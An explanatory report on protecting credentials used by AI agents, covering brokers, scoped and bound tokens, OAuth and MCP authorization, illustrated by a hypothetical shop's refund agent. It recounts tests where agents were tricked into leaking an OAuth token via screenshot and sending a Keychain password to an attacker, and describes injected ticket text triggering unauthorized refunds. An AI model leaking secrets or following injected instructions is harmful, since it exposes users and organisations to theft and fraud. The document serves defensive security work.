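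Another test, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account and that the agent had full access to the user's computer. The attacker asked for an OAuth token but told the agent not to show it in the chat, saying that would be a security risk. The agent displayed it in a terminal window instead. The attacker then reset the agent, which removed the conversation from its context, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent no longer had any record that the window contained a secret, and it posted the screenshot, with the token visible, to the chat.

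The model's safeguards held in some tests. One Claude-based agent said it had live credentials in its context but refused to write code that would expose them. Another agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account before warning the user to revoke it. In *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk told IT Brew that attackers have to work "long and slow" to trick an agent.

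OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read. Kirk and Daly consider a password manager or Apple's Keychain much safer. But in one of their tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a Wi-Fi password out of the Keychain and sent it to the attacker. It could do this because the user had earlier chosen to "always allow" access to certain items. Encryption protects a secret from someone who copies the file, but not from an agent with permission to open the store. A vault that gives the agent a secret therefore leaves it within the model's reach. To keep the secret out of reach, the component that holds it must also make the call that uses it.

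### How a broker handles a request

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a research prototype of such a broker in detail, and Corvic's vault follows the same pattern. For a £30 refund on ticket 4711, the steps would be:

1. The sub-agent names the billing connector and supplies the order number and amount. A connector is the broker's record of a service, with its address, the secret it needs and the place in the request where the secret belongs. The sub-agent sees the connector's name but not the secret.
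2. The broker identifies the caller and checks the destination. CapSeal compares the type of request, the host and the path with what the caller may use, and checks that the body has the expected structure.
3. The broker refuses any authorization header that came from the agent. Otherwise, injected text could supply the attacker's own key for a permitted service, and the agent might deliver the shop's data to the attacker's account there.
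4. The broker adds the billing token inside its own process and sends the request to billing.
5. The broker removes any secrets from the reply before the sub-agent receives it, and keeps them out of its logs. A service that repeats the request's headers in an error message would otherwise return the token to the model.

The second step matters even when the broker and the agent run on the same machine. If the broker served every local program, any of them could use the billing token, much as any caller on the network can use the shop's admin API. CapSeal uses the operating system to identify the calling process and ties each permission to one session, so another program cannot reuse it.

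*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's broker, which runs in its own container (an isolated environment for a program) beside the agent's container. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the broker adds the key and forwards them. An earlier audit had found credentials in shell settings, in project files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. With the broker, the agent's container holds no credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker, within its limits on destination, rate and size.

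Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts asked for an API key, both systems revealed it every time, while CapSeal never did. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, so speed is a poor reason not to use a broker.

The same experiment couldn't show whether a broker prevents misuse. Jin and colleagues also prompted the agents to send authenticated requests to forbidden destinations, but no such request succeeded in any of the three systems, including the unprotected ones. CapSeal's checks may still work as designed.

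### Binding a secret to one destination

If the sub-agent could choose where to send the billing token, text from the ticket might lead it to choose the attacker's website, and the broker would add the token to that request. A broker therefore has to bind each secret to one origin, a specific combination of protocol, host name and port.

Checking the address once is not enough. Billing might return a redirect to another site, perhaps because of a bug, and a broker that followed it automatically could send the token there. The broker should either refuse redirects or treat each one as a new request, checking the address again and attaching the token only if the origin still matches.

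DNS rebinding is another way to get around a check. DNS translates host names into network addresses, and whoever controls a name can change its address after the broker checks it but before the broker connects. The broker can prevent this by connecting to the address it checked. It should also verify the server's certificate, so that a different machine cannot impersonate the billing service.

A sub-agent whose code can reach the cloud metadata endpoint can get the machine's own credentials without going through the broker. The shop has to block the endpoint for the agent's code or run that code on a machine with no cloud permissions.

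### Corvic's tests of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. In two experiments, they ran code in the product's sandbox and looked for credentials as an agent's code might. The first experiment had access only to a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the second only to one for GitHub.

They defined the expected result of each probe in advance and included checks in both directions. A call to the right service had to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. Calls to other services had to arrive without the credential. In total, they evaluated 16 probes in seven control domains:

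| Control domain | Probes |
|---|---|
| Adding the credential only for the right host | 5 |
| Environment variables of the process | 2 |
| Files and mounted secrets | 2 |
| No disclosure to other origins | 2 |
| Credential invisible to the calling code | 2 |
| Cloud metadata endpoints blocked | 2 |
| Authorized connector works | 1 |

All 16 checks gave the expected result. The GitHub call returned an authenticated account even though the code supplied no credential. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three echo services, which return whatever they receive, got no authorization header. A call to OpenAI's API failed because it lacked authentication, even with the GitHub connector attached. Requests to the metadata endpoints of Google Cloud and AWS timed out after six seconds.

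FRED rejected the connector's request because the connector was set up to send the key in an authorization header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the 16 probes and describe it as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since the credential did not reach anyone who should not have had it.

Because the FRED call never succeeded, the first experiment did not confirm that the vault could use the key, so the key's absence elsewhere is weaker evidence that the vault protected it. Only the GitHub connector provides a full demonstration. Correcting the FRED connector could expose the key in logs, which often record full web addresses. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing secrets from addresses and headers in logs, but none of their probes tested this.

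The results show that one configuration of the product worked as intended on one day. The vault's maker chose the probes and ran them in its own account. Sixteen probes cannot establish a failure rate, and a search for known patterns can miss a credential in an unfamiliar format. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirect chains, DNS rebinding or the capture of tokens during an OAuth refresh, in which a program exchanges a long-lived token for a new access token. They also did not test a compromised destination or run an established set of prompt-injection attacks, which they name as the most valuable next step.

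They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are their own judgements and are useful only for setting priorities.

| Threat | Without vault | With vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another origin | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running program | 20 | 4 |
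| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The over-privileged connector's rating falls only from 20 to 15, even though vault sellers have an incentive to rate the benefits generously. They explain that a valid token with write permission keeps that permission wherever it is stored.

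### A safe token and a wrong refund

Suppose the shop installs a broker, and text in ticket 4711 leads the orchestrator to ask the sub-agent for a £500 refund on an order the worker never mentioned. The sub-agent names the billing connector. The broker confirms that the call comes from the sub-agent, that it is going to billing and that the order number and amount are in the right format. It then adds the billing token to the call and removes any trace of it from the reply. This keeps the token from leaking, but billing still pays the refund and the shop loses £500.

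Checking the format more strictly would help a little. The broker could reject any amount above £50, but it would still pay £50 on the wrong order, because the request doesn't show which order the worker meant. Apelblat describes the same gap in a support system where someone files a ticket to reset the password on an administrator's account. One agent extracts the account number from the ticket and another resets the password. Both work as designed, but neither checks whether the sender has any right to that account.

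An attacker who copied the token would no longer need the agent. With the broker, an attacker has to influence the agent again for every refund, and the shop can stop them by disabling the connector. This advantage is smaller when the attacker controls the agent's machine, as in the METR key theft.

### Every secret in one place

A common objection to brokers is that they create a single target, as the Composio intrusion showed on a large scale. Kenney and colleagues give an earlier example from June 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for applications on its platform. The company advised affected users to replace their secrets, although the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took all of them.

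Jin and colleagues accept that the broker is a "high-value target". CapSeal's guarantees hold only if the attacker has not gained full administrative control of the machine, since that would let them read the broker's memory or replace its program. Jin and colleagues propose moving the broker into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the operating system, but they leave this out of their prototype and for later work.

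Going without a broker is also risky, because a company's secrets end up spread across prompts, settings and developers' computers, as the audit in *Caging the Agents* found. Stealing one copy exposes less than breaching a broker would, but many copies are easier to steal, and nobody may know that they exist. A broker gives the company one place to replace or disable a credential, which matters because exposed secrets often keep working for years, as GitGuardian's figures on old leaks showed.

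The objection is strongest against a service that holds credentials for thousands of companies, and much weaker against small brokers that each serve one agent. The shop could give the refund sub-agent a broker that holds only the billing token, and give the orchestrator another that holds the helpdesk and customer-records tokens. Neither broker should run a language model, and both should run in isolation from the agents and tool servers they serve. An attacker who broke into the sub-agent's broker would then get one credential instead of three, but could still use it to make any refund the billing service can make.

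## Limiting what each credential can do

A broker makes the billing token harder to steal, but the token still permits any refund on any order. To reduce the damage from a misled agent or a breached broker, the shop has to replace the token with a credential that permits less. For ticket 4711, the credential would permit one refund of up to £50 on one order, during the few minutes the agent needs.

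### An illustration of excess authority

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the shop's billing key allows six operations on 40,000 customer accounts for 90 days, but handling ticket 4711 requires only one operation on one account for five minutes. The excess access multiplies quickly across operations, accounts and time.

| | Billing key | Ticket 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 | 1 |
| Accounts | 40,000 | 1 |
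| Minutes | 129,600 | 5 |
| Product | 31,104,000,000 | 5 |

The key grants about 6.2 billion times what the task needs. Cutting its lifetime from 90 days to five minutes would reduce that to 240,000 times, and restricting it to one account without changing the lifetime would reduce it to about 156,000 times.

This ratio measures excess authority, not risk. Looking up a balance counts the same as issuing a refund, and the likelihood of an attack is not included. An attacker's program may need only a few minutes, so shortening a credential's lifetime does not reduce the risk in proportion. The ratio also excludes amounts, so a key for one refund on one account for five minutes scores a perfect one to one even if it permits a refund of £5,000.

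### Five levels of least privilege

An agent's authority depends on more than its keys. The shop can narrow it at five levels.

| Level | Grant for ticket 4711 | What the ticket's text could cause without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | Tools for reading the ticket, looking up the customer, replying and requesting a refund | A web request to the admin API |
| Whether this step needs the tool | Only the ticket tool while the agent reads the ticket | A refund before the agent has looked up the order |
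| Which arguments the call may contain | This customer, this order, at most £50 | A £500 refund, or one on another order |
| How much data comes back | The order's status and price | A home address in the reply |
| What a sub-agent receives | Authority for this one refund | Use of the sub-agent's token on any order |

Many developers limit only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools to expose but do not authorize each call by default. An agent with a refund tool can therefore propose a refund of any amount on any order.

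For the second level, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends splitting the agent in two. A planner, which may need no tools, writes the full list of steps before the agent reads any outside text. An executor then carries out each step with access only to the tool for that step. If a plan first calculates a total and then emails it, the executor cannot send email during the calculation. But hostile text can still change the data that passes from one step to the next, such as the refund amount. Ticket 4711 fits this design imperfectly, as it does the planner that Wang and colleagues describe, because whether a refund is due depends on the complaint.

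The customer-records service should apply the fourth limit itself. If it returns the whole record and relies on the model to ignore the address, the address still enters the model's context.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to set the fifth limit for coding agents. The program that hosts the agents sets a ceiling for the whole task before any of them has read the project's files or a tool's output. When an agent creates a sub-agent, it proposes a grant for it, which has to fit under that ceiling. (How authority narrows over several such steps is a subject for later.)

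### Why ordinary scopes are too coarse

An OAuth scope cannot express most of these limits, including the £50 one. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob", which also includes the arguments. A scope covers only the operator, so a customer who permits one transfer also permits later ones.

Finer scopes don't solve this. If the shop created a scope for every account and every whole-pound limit up to £50, it would have two million scopes. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. Sharma and colleagues give the example of paying a quarter of a bank balance, where the amount depends on what another bank's server returns.

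Even the existing scopes are hard to choose between. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 API methods accept scopes from more than one branch of its permission hierarchy. In Outlook, the Mail.Read permission looks like a subset of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't one, so a developer who goes by the names can easily pick the wrong scope.

#### Rich Authorization Requests

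Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, let a client request permission with structured data instead of a short string. Each entry has a type, and whoever runs the API defines the fields for that type. If the shop defined a type for refunds, the entry for ticket 4711 might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "account": "C-1182",
  "order": "A-20931",
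  "max_amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "50.00" }
}
```

The authorization server can show these details to the worker and, once she approves, tie them to the token. The billing service must then check each refund against them, because the extra fields offer no protection if it reads only the ordinary scope.

Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known at approval, so a task with many calls requires a series of separate approvals. This matters less for ticket 4711, because the worker sets the £50 limit at the start and ordinary software can look up the account and order before she approves. The objection is much stronger when one service's response determines what the agent should request from the next.

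The extension also does not specify who fills in the fields. Surapani and colleagues consider this the unsolved part, because the worker gave her instructions in a sentence but billing needs an account, an order and an amount. If a model that has read the complaint translates her sentence into those fields, the customer can influence the limit.

### Issuing a credential when the agent needs it

A token for one order does not work for the next ticket, so the shop cannot create it months in advance. With just-in-time issuance, a token service creates the credential when the agent proposes a call. But the agent then needs a way to prove its identity before it has a credential.

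Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. Their solution is to give the running program an identity that proves only which program it is, and to issue authority for an action separately. For ticket 4711, the process could run as follows:

1. The platform that runs the refund sub-agent gives it a workload identity, a short-lived proof that this is the shop's refund program. Billing does not accept this proof as permission for anything.
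2. The sub-agent's broker presents the proof to the token service and asks for permission to refund £30 on the order.
3. The token service checks the request against the worker's limit and the shop's own rules.
4. It issues a token that only billing accepts, for one refund of £30 on that order within five minutes.
5. The broker attaches the token to the request, and billing checks the details and marks the token as used.

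Step 3 determines whether the arrangement protects anything. A token service that grants whatever the sub-agent requests would issue a valid five-minute token for a £500 refund. The service must get the worker's limit from her original request, by a route that neither model can alter. If the workload identity in step 1 could itself authorize refunds, it would be another all-purpose key.

### Which identity the agent acts under

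The orchestrator mostly reads, but its helpdesk token can also post replies. The shop could give it separate identities for reading and writing, and make the write identity available only for the reply. Text in the ticket then couldn't cause the agent to change anything at the helpdesk while it was still collecting information. The restriction has to be based on what a request does rather than its technical type, because TicketOracle's admin API deleted accounts in response to ordinary read requests. A read-only identity also doesn't prevent private data from being included in a later reply.

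A second choice is whether the agent uses one service account for the whole support team or a separate identity for each worker. A shared account needs permission for everything any team member may do, so a trainee who is not allowed to issue refunds could still get one issued by asking the agent. If the agent acts under the trainee's own identity, the billing service can reject the request.

Per-user identities are better for requests like the one in ticket 4711, but they are not narrow enough by themselves. An experienced worker may have the right to refund any order, and an agent with all her rights could do the same, so her token also needs to be limited to the task. Jobs that run overnight with no worker present still need a service account, and a mistake in its permissions can do serious harm. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns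 that a misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

A credential that expires stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it. The best lifetime depends on the job. A five-minute token is long enough for one refund, but an agent that spends an hour investigating a complaint would have to keep renewing it, and each renewal should check the worker's authority again.

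*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between whether each call was authorized when the agent made it and whether the agent's authority lasted only as long as it was needed. An agent that made one correct refund with a 90-day key and then did nothing else would meet the first condition but not the second, because it would hold unneeded authority for the other 89 days.

Some services offer only long-lived keys. The shop then has to rotate them, replacing each key with a new one at regular intervals. Rotation limits how long a stolen copy works but doesn't change the key's permissions. Monthly rotation would have helped little in the Key Vault case, where the agent needed five minutes.

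Other events should end a credential early. Those listed by Surapani and colleagues include a finished or cancelled task, a leak, a detected injection, unusual calls, and a change to the model or its prompt. They also recommend recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired instead of deleting it, so that an investigator can still find out which agent issued a refund last month.

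### How much excess authority agents have

The earliest large measurement comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They searched the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from one online marketplace for calls to sensitive programming interfaces. They found network calls in 1,438 applications (56%), system calls such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file access in 613 and direct memory access in 25. MCP servers often run directly on a user's machine with little isolation, so a compromised one may be able to use all of the user's access.

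The study checks only whether a program contains these calls, so its figures show how much damage such programs could do, but not how many have more access than they need. A weather server, for example, has to use the network, and the analysis would flag it even if it contacted only the weather service.

To measure excess privilege, researchers have to compare what a program can do with what its task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) does this for agent skills and reports that 6,590 of 68,312, or just under 10%, were over-privileged.

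Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison for the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They counted the API methods each connector's requested permissions allowed, then calculated the smallest number that would support its tools.

| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, needed | Claude, requested | Claude, needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
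| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only read features but requested permission to change and delete emails and events. The extra permission requested by Claude's file-storage connector was optional. These figures date from 2025, and both companies may have changed their connectors since. The problem is also older than agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research in which 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary scopes.

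Agents also use more privilege than they need when they choose between tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. Benchmarks of this kind contain only cases with a clear answer. ToolPrivBench, for example, excludes scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

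### Working out permissions from the task

If the shop asks a language model to decide which permissions a task needs, the model may grant too few or too many. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions the task required and granted sensitive ones it didn't use. Telling the model to be stricter would reduce the unneeded grants but cause it to leave out more required permissions. Two research systems, MiniScope and PAuth, instead leave most of the decision to ordinary software.

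#### MiniScope

MiniScope uses services' existing OAuth scopes. It reads each service's documentation to find which API methods each scope permits, and places one scope above another if the first permits everything the second does and more. The agent starts with no permissions. When a user makes a request, the agent submits the API calls it plans to make, and MiniScope looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers them.

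MiniScope counts the methods each scope permits. Among the sets of scopes that cover every planned call, it selects the one with the lowest total. If that set includes a new scope, MiniScope asks the user to allow it once, for this session or always, or to refuse it. MiniScope keeps the real credentials itself and attaches them only to calls within the granted scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. It added 1–6% to the time an agent took. The researchers also asked five language models to choose the scopes. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and the open ones in 20–34%. Because MiniScope's own cost formula defines the right answer, the comparison shows that models are poor at solving this particular problem but doesn't show that MiniScope's solution is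 always the safest.

The formula's weakness is that it counts methods and ignores the data they reach. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading only public events ranks above a more general scope for reading events because it permits more methods. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* raises the related problem that there may be no single smallest grant. One scope might let the shop's agent see the status of every order, and another the full details of recent orders. Neither contains the other, so choosing between them requires judging which data matters more.

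MiniScope also limits access only by scope. It could withhold the refund permission until the worker approved it, but after that it would allow a £500 refund as well as a £30 one.

#### PAuth

PAuth, proposed by Sharma and colleagues, checks the arguments as well. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to every service involved. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program in a restricted language, and ordinary software then extracts rules for the calls that service should expect. The model receives the task and the tool descriptions but no outside data, so a hostile ticket cannot reach it.

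Suppose the worker writes, "Refund the delivery charge on the order linked to ticket 4711 if it is £50 or less." The instruction permits one refund, for that charge on that order. Billing must also check that the agent didn't invent the order number or the charge, so each service signs the values it returns and a record of how it produced them. The agent passes this signed data to billing, which checks the signatures, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the proposed refund. If the two differ, billing refers the refund to the worker.

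The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, with GPT-4.1 as the main translator. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. When the task descriptions were complete, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and stopped all 634 calls to ask the user, so the protection still depends on the user refusing. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

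A perfect score on clear tasks that the researchers edited themselves is weak evidence about messier ones. They argue that a faulty translation would nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This is convincing for amounts and account numbers but less so for conditions, because a translation that dropped "if it is £50 or less" would permit a larger refund without needing a chance match.

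PAuth also requires services to see the user's task and run a language model, or to have a trusted proxy do this for them. The helpdesk company would learn what the worker had asked the shop's other services to do.

#### ToolMinimize

Least privilege also applies to the data an agent sends out. If the shop's agent asks a courier about a parcel, the courier needs the tracking number but not the complaint. Li and Xu found that even when models were told to protect privacy, 36–76% of tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Their system, ToolMinimize, instead rewrites the arguments after the model produces them. It can delete a field, generalize it, replace it with a harmless value or shorten it.

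ToolMinimize scores each piece of private data by multiplying its sensitivity (1 to 4), the receiving service's exposure level (0.2 to 1) and its necessity (0 if the tool needs the data, 1 if not). In one example, an agent sends a weather service the name and full address of a cancer hospital. The name scores 4, the street 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which is all the forecast needs, and the score falls to 0.

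On 307 calls by three models, ToolMinimize reduced the total score by 81–92%, typically in under two milliseconds per call. The score includes only data that ToolMinimize detects, so the true reduction is smaller than reported. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and an optional language-analysis component raised this to 73.9%. ToolMinimize doesn't defend against prompt injection, which Li and Xu leave out of scope.

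### When nobody knows the task in advance

The main objection to narrow credentials is that people use agents because they cannot list every step beforehand. An agent whose grant is too tight fails at legitimate work, and if it keeps asking for more authority, the user learns to approve everything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* accepts that tight grants can block legitimate work, and argues that a useful agent needs authority that can change during a task.

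The available tests support the worry about blocked work. PAuth allowed all 100 tasks only after the researchers had completed the task descriptions. With the original wording, it allowed 71 and interrupted the user in the other 29, because details were missing or were in a file the agent had not yet read. The worker's actual request for ticket 4711 would probably also cause an interruption, because she asked for a refund of "up to £50" and left the amount to the agent's judgement. PAuth asks the user before accepting any value that depends on a model's judgement.

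ToolMinimize kept every call technically valid, but when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks from start to finish, only 16 gave an equivalent result. In the other four, ToolMinimize had removed an address that a maps tool needed. It also rewrote 10% of harmless test inputs. SkillScope reports a better result, with restrictions that cut over-privileged actions by 88.56% while legitimate tasks still finished.

Evidence about the burden on users is much thinner. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of them, depending on the type of user. If those rates held for a support worker with 50 tickets a day, she would see between 9 and 30 prompts. No real people took part, so the simulation cannot show whether users would read the prompts. The simulated user who always chose "Always allow" avoided all but the first few prompts, and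 the agent then kept every permission it had requested.

The objection is therefore serious for a general-purpose assistant, and nobody has yet measured how real users respond to such prompts over months of work. It is weaker for an agent that does routine work. Most support tickets involve a few kinds of request, and the shop can write a standard grant for each. Noyan proposes a similar arrangement in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, in which each role has a maximum set of permissions, a classifier narrows that set to the current task, and certain combinations of permissions are banned. For example, the shop might forbid the agent from both reading other customers' records and replying to a ticket in the same session.

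MCP's guidance is to start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary. Under standard grants, the worker would see a prompt only for an unusual request, such as a refund above her limit. The prompt should include the order and the amount. If it mentions only permission to issue refunds, she will probably approve it, since she asked the agent to issue a refund.

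## Authenticating components and binding tokens to one service

A credential for one £30 refund protects the shop only if the billing service checks three things: which program is calling, whether that program is the rightful holder of the token it presents, and whether the authorization server issued the token for billing. Each check has its own mechanism, and if billing gets any one of them wrong, it can pay a refund it should have refused.

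| Question for billing | Mechanism | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling? | Workload identity with mutual TLS | SPIFFE |
| Is the caller the token's rightful holder? | Proof of possession | DPoP (RFC 9449) or certificate-bound tokens (RFC 8705) |
| Is the token for this service? | Audience binding | Resource indicators (RFC 8707) |

### Which program is calling

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally authenticates only the server. When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser checks the bank's certificate, but the bank doesn't know who the customer is until they log in. In mutual TLS, the caller presents a certificate too. Each side signs data exchanged at the start of the connection with the private key that matches its certificate, so an attacker who copies the certificate without the key can't impersonate its owner.

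The harder part is getting a certificate to each program without first giving it a password to collect one. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, does this by having the platform identify the program. For the refund sub-agent, it works like this:

1. The sub-agent starts and asks a SPIFFE service on the same machine for an identity. It presents no secret.
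2. The service asks the operating system and the container platform about the calling process, such as which account it runs under and which software image it came from.
3. If the answers match an entry that an administrator registered earlier, the service issues a certificate naming the program as the shop's refund sub-agent. The certificate is often valid for only about an hour, and the service replaces it automatically.
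4. The sub-agent connects to billing with mutual TLS, and each checks the other's certificate.
5. Billing looks up whether the program named in the certificate may request refunds.

Developers can easily forget the last step, which is to make the admin API accept only the technicians' own tools, by name. If the API started requiring a certificate but accepted any that the shop had issued, the web-fetch tool might still get in. Some platforms run a proxy beside each program that adds mutual TLS to its outgoing connections, so a request caused by text in ticket 4711 would arrive with a valid certificate.

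The sub-agent has the same certificate whether the refund came from the worker's instruction or from a sentence in the complaint.

### Whether the caller is the token's rightful holder

A bearer token works for anyone who copies it. Proof of possession removes that property by tying the token to a private key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the sub-agent's broker would do this:

1. The broker creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
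2. When it requests a token, it sends a short signed proof that contains the public key. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of that key into the token.
3. With each request to billing, the broker sends the token and a new proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. Billing checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses a proof that is too old. It can also remember the unique numbers and refuse a proof it has seen before.

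Certificate-bound tokens achieve the same with mutual TLS. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the caller's certificate into the token, and billing compares it with the certificate on the connection. A shop that already uses mutual TLS needs no separate proofs. However, the token stops working when the caller's certificate changes, which may be every hour with SPIFFE. And if a load balancer ends the encrypted connection in front of billing, billing can't check the certificate unless the load balancer passes on its details in a way that callers cannot forge.

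Both methods stop someone who found the token in a log from using it. They do much less against someone who can operate the machine that holds the key, as METR's attacker could after adding a login of their own. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so a faulty proxy could change £30 to £500 without invalidating the proof. The shop can require proofs only at its own services, because the helpdesk company decides what its API accepts.

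### Whether the token is for this service

With resource indicators, a client requesting a token uses the `resource` parameter to name the service it wants to call. The authorization server can then write that service into the token's audience field, and the service compares the field with its own identifier.

A failed comparison can be confusing because the token is otherwise valid. Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed* (2026), a troubleshooting page from a company that sells API gateways, describes a token that has the right issuer, a good signature and time left before it expires, but that the server must still reject. It advises developers to compare the two identifiers side by side. The cause is often harmless, such as a trailing slash on one address. A developer in a hurry could also clear the error by switching off the check, and the shop would notice no change until somebody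 misused a token.

The comparison can only separate services that have different identifiers. If the shop put one gateway in front of the helpdesk, customer records and billing and gave all three the same audience, each service would accept tokens issued for the others. Giving each service its own identifier avoids this, even behind a shared gateway. In Zuplo's example, a token for an orders server fails at the billing server beside it.

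Audience binding also needs an authorization server that supports it. A server that ignores the parameter may issue tokens with no audience, or with one that covers the whole company, and the billing service should reject both.

### Token passthrough at the ticket tool server

Suppose the shop puts a tool server for tickets between the orchestrator and the helpdesk. A developer then adds a tool that refunds delivery charges, so that the agent can settle simple complaints without the refund sub-agent. The server has no billing token of its own, so when the orchestrator calls the new tool, the server forwards the token that came with the call, and billing accepts it and pays the refund.

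This is token passthrough, and it works because of a check that billing never makes:

| Part of the token | Value | Billing's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | From the shop's sign-in service | Is it genuine? | Pass |
| Expiry | In ten minutes | Is the token still valid? | Pass |
| Scope | "write" | Does it permit changes? | Pass |
| Audience | Ticket tool server | None | Should have failed |

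The orchestrator was never supposed to have access to billing, but it now has a route there, and so does anyone who can influence the orchestrator through a ticket. Mutual TLS might not have stopped the refund, because billing may have had good reason to accept connections from the ticket tool server. Proof of possession would have stopped the refund if billing had enforced it, because the tool server does not have the orchestrator's private key.

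*Security Best Practices*, in the official Model Context Protocol documentation, lists further harms from token passthrough. It can bypass rate limits and other controls that depend on who a token is for. It can also make logs misleading, because the receiving service may record an identity other than the forwarding server's. If several services accept the same token, an intruder in the shop's ticket tool server could collect the token of every worker who used the agent that day and present them to billing.

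The correct exchange uses two tokens:

1. The orchestrator sends the ticket tool server a token whose audience is that server.
2. The ticket tool server checks the signature, issuer, expiry, audience and scope, and refuses the call if any of them is wrong.
3. It asks the authorization server for a second token, for billing. It proves its own identity and presents the worker's token to show for whom it is acting. (This is token exchange, which raises questions of its own about whose authority passes along the chain.)
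4. The authorization server decides whether the ticket tool server may request refunds for this worker. If so, it issues a token with billing as its audience, limited to this order and £50.
5. Billing checks the second token, including its audience, and compares the refund with the limit.

At the fourth step, the shop decides whether to allow refunds through the ticket tool server, a decision that passthrough had skipped. Nobody had approved them, so the authorization server should refuse, and the developer would learn that the new tool needs permission.

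*ADR-005* (2025), a design record from a project that connects agents to the file-sharing platform Nextcloud, reports this fault in the project's own MCP server and calls it a critical vulnerability. The server had passed the tokens it received to Nextcloud's APIs. After the fix, clients name the MCP server in the `resource` parameter, and the server checks that the token was issued for it. Microsoft (2026) describes the two-token pattern in a system it helped a customer build, where a voice assistant finds documents through an MCP server. The server validates the incoming token and uses what Microsoft calls an on-behalf-of flow to call other APIs for the user.

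### MCP authorization in the revision of 28 July 2026

MCP makes many of these rules mandatory for tool servers that support authorization over web connections. MCP's authorization rules have changed several times since they first appeared, so a tutorial from early 2025 is out of date.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | First authorization rules. The tool server also acted as the authorization server. |
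| 18 June 2025 | The tool server became a resource server, which accepts tokens but does not issue them. Clients had to name it in the `resource` parameter, and passthrough was forbidden. |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents became the preferred way for an unknown client to identify itself. |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check who issued an authorization response and keep credentials for different authorization servers apart. Dynamic Client Registration is deprecated. |

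The June 2025 change matters most for trust boundaries because it separated the party that grants access from the party that provides the tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that after the authorization server grants access, the tool server still has to check the token's audience and apply the scopes and its own policy.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, the shop's orchestrator would connect to the ticket tool server as follows:

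1. The orchestrator sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the location of a metadata document and, ideally, the scopes the request needs.
2. The orchestrator reads the document to find the authorization server, then reads that server's own metadata.
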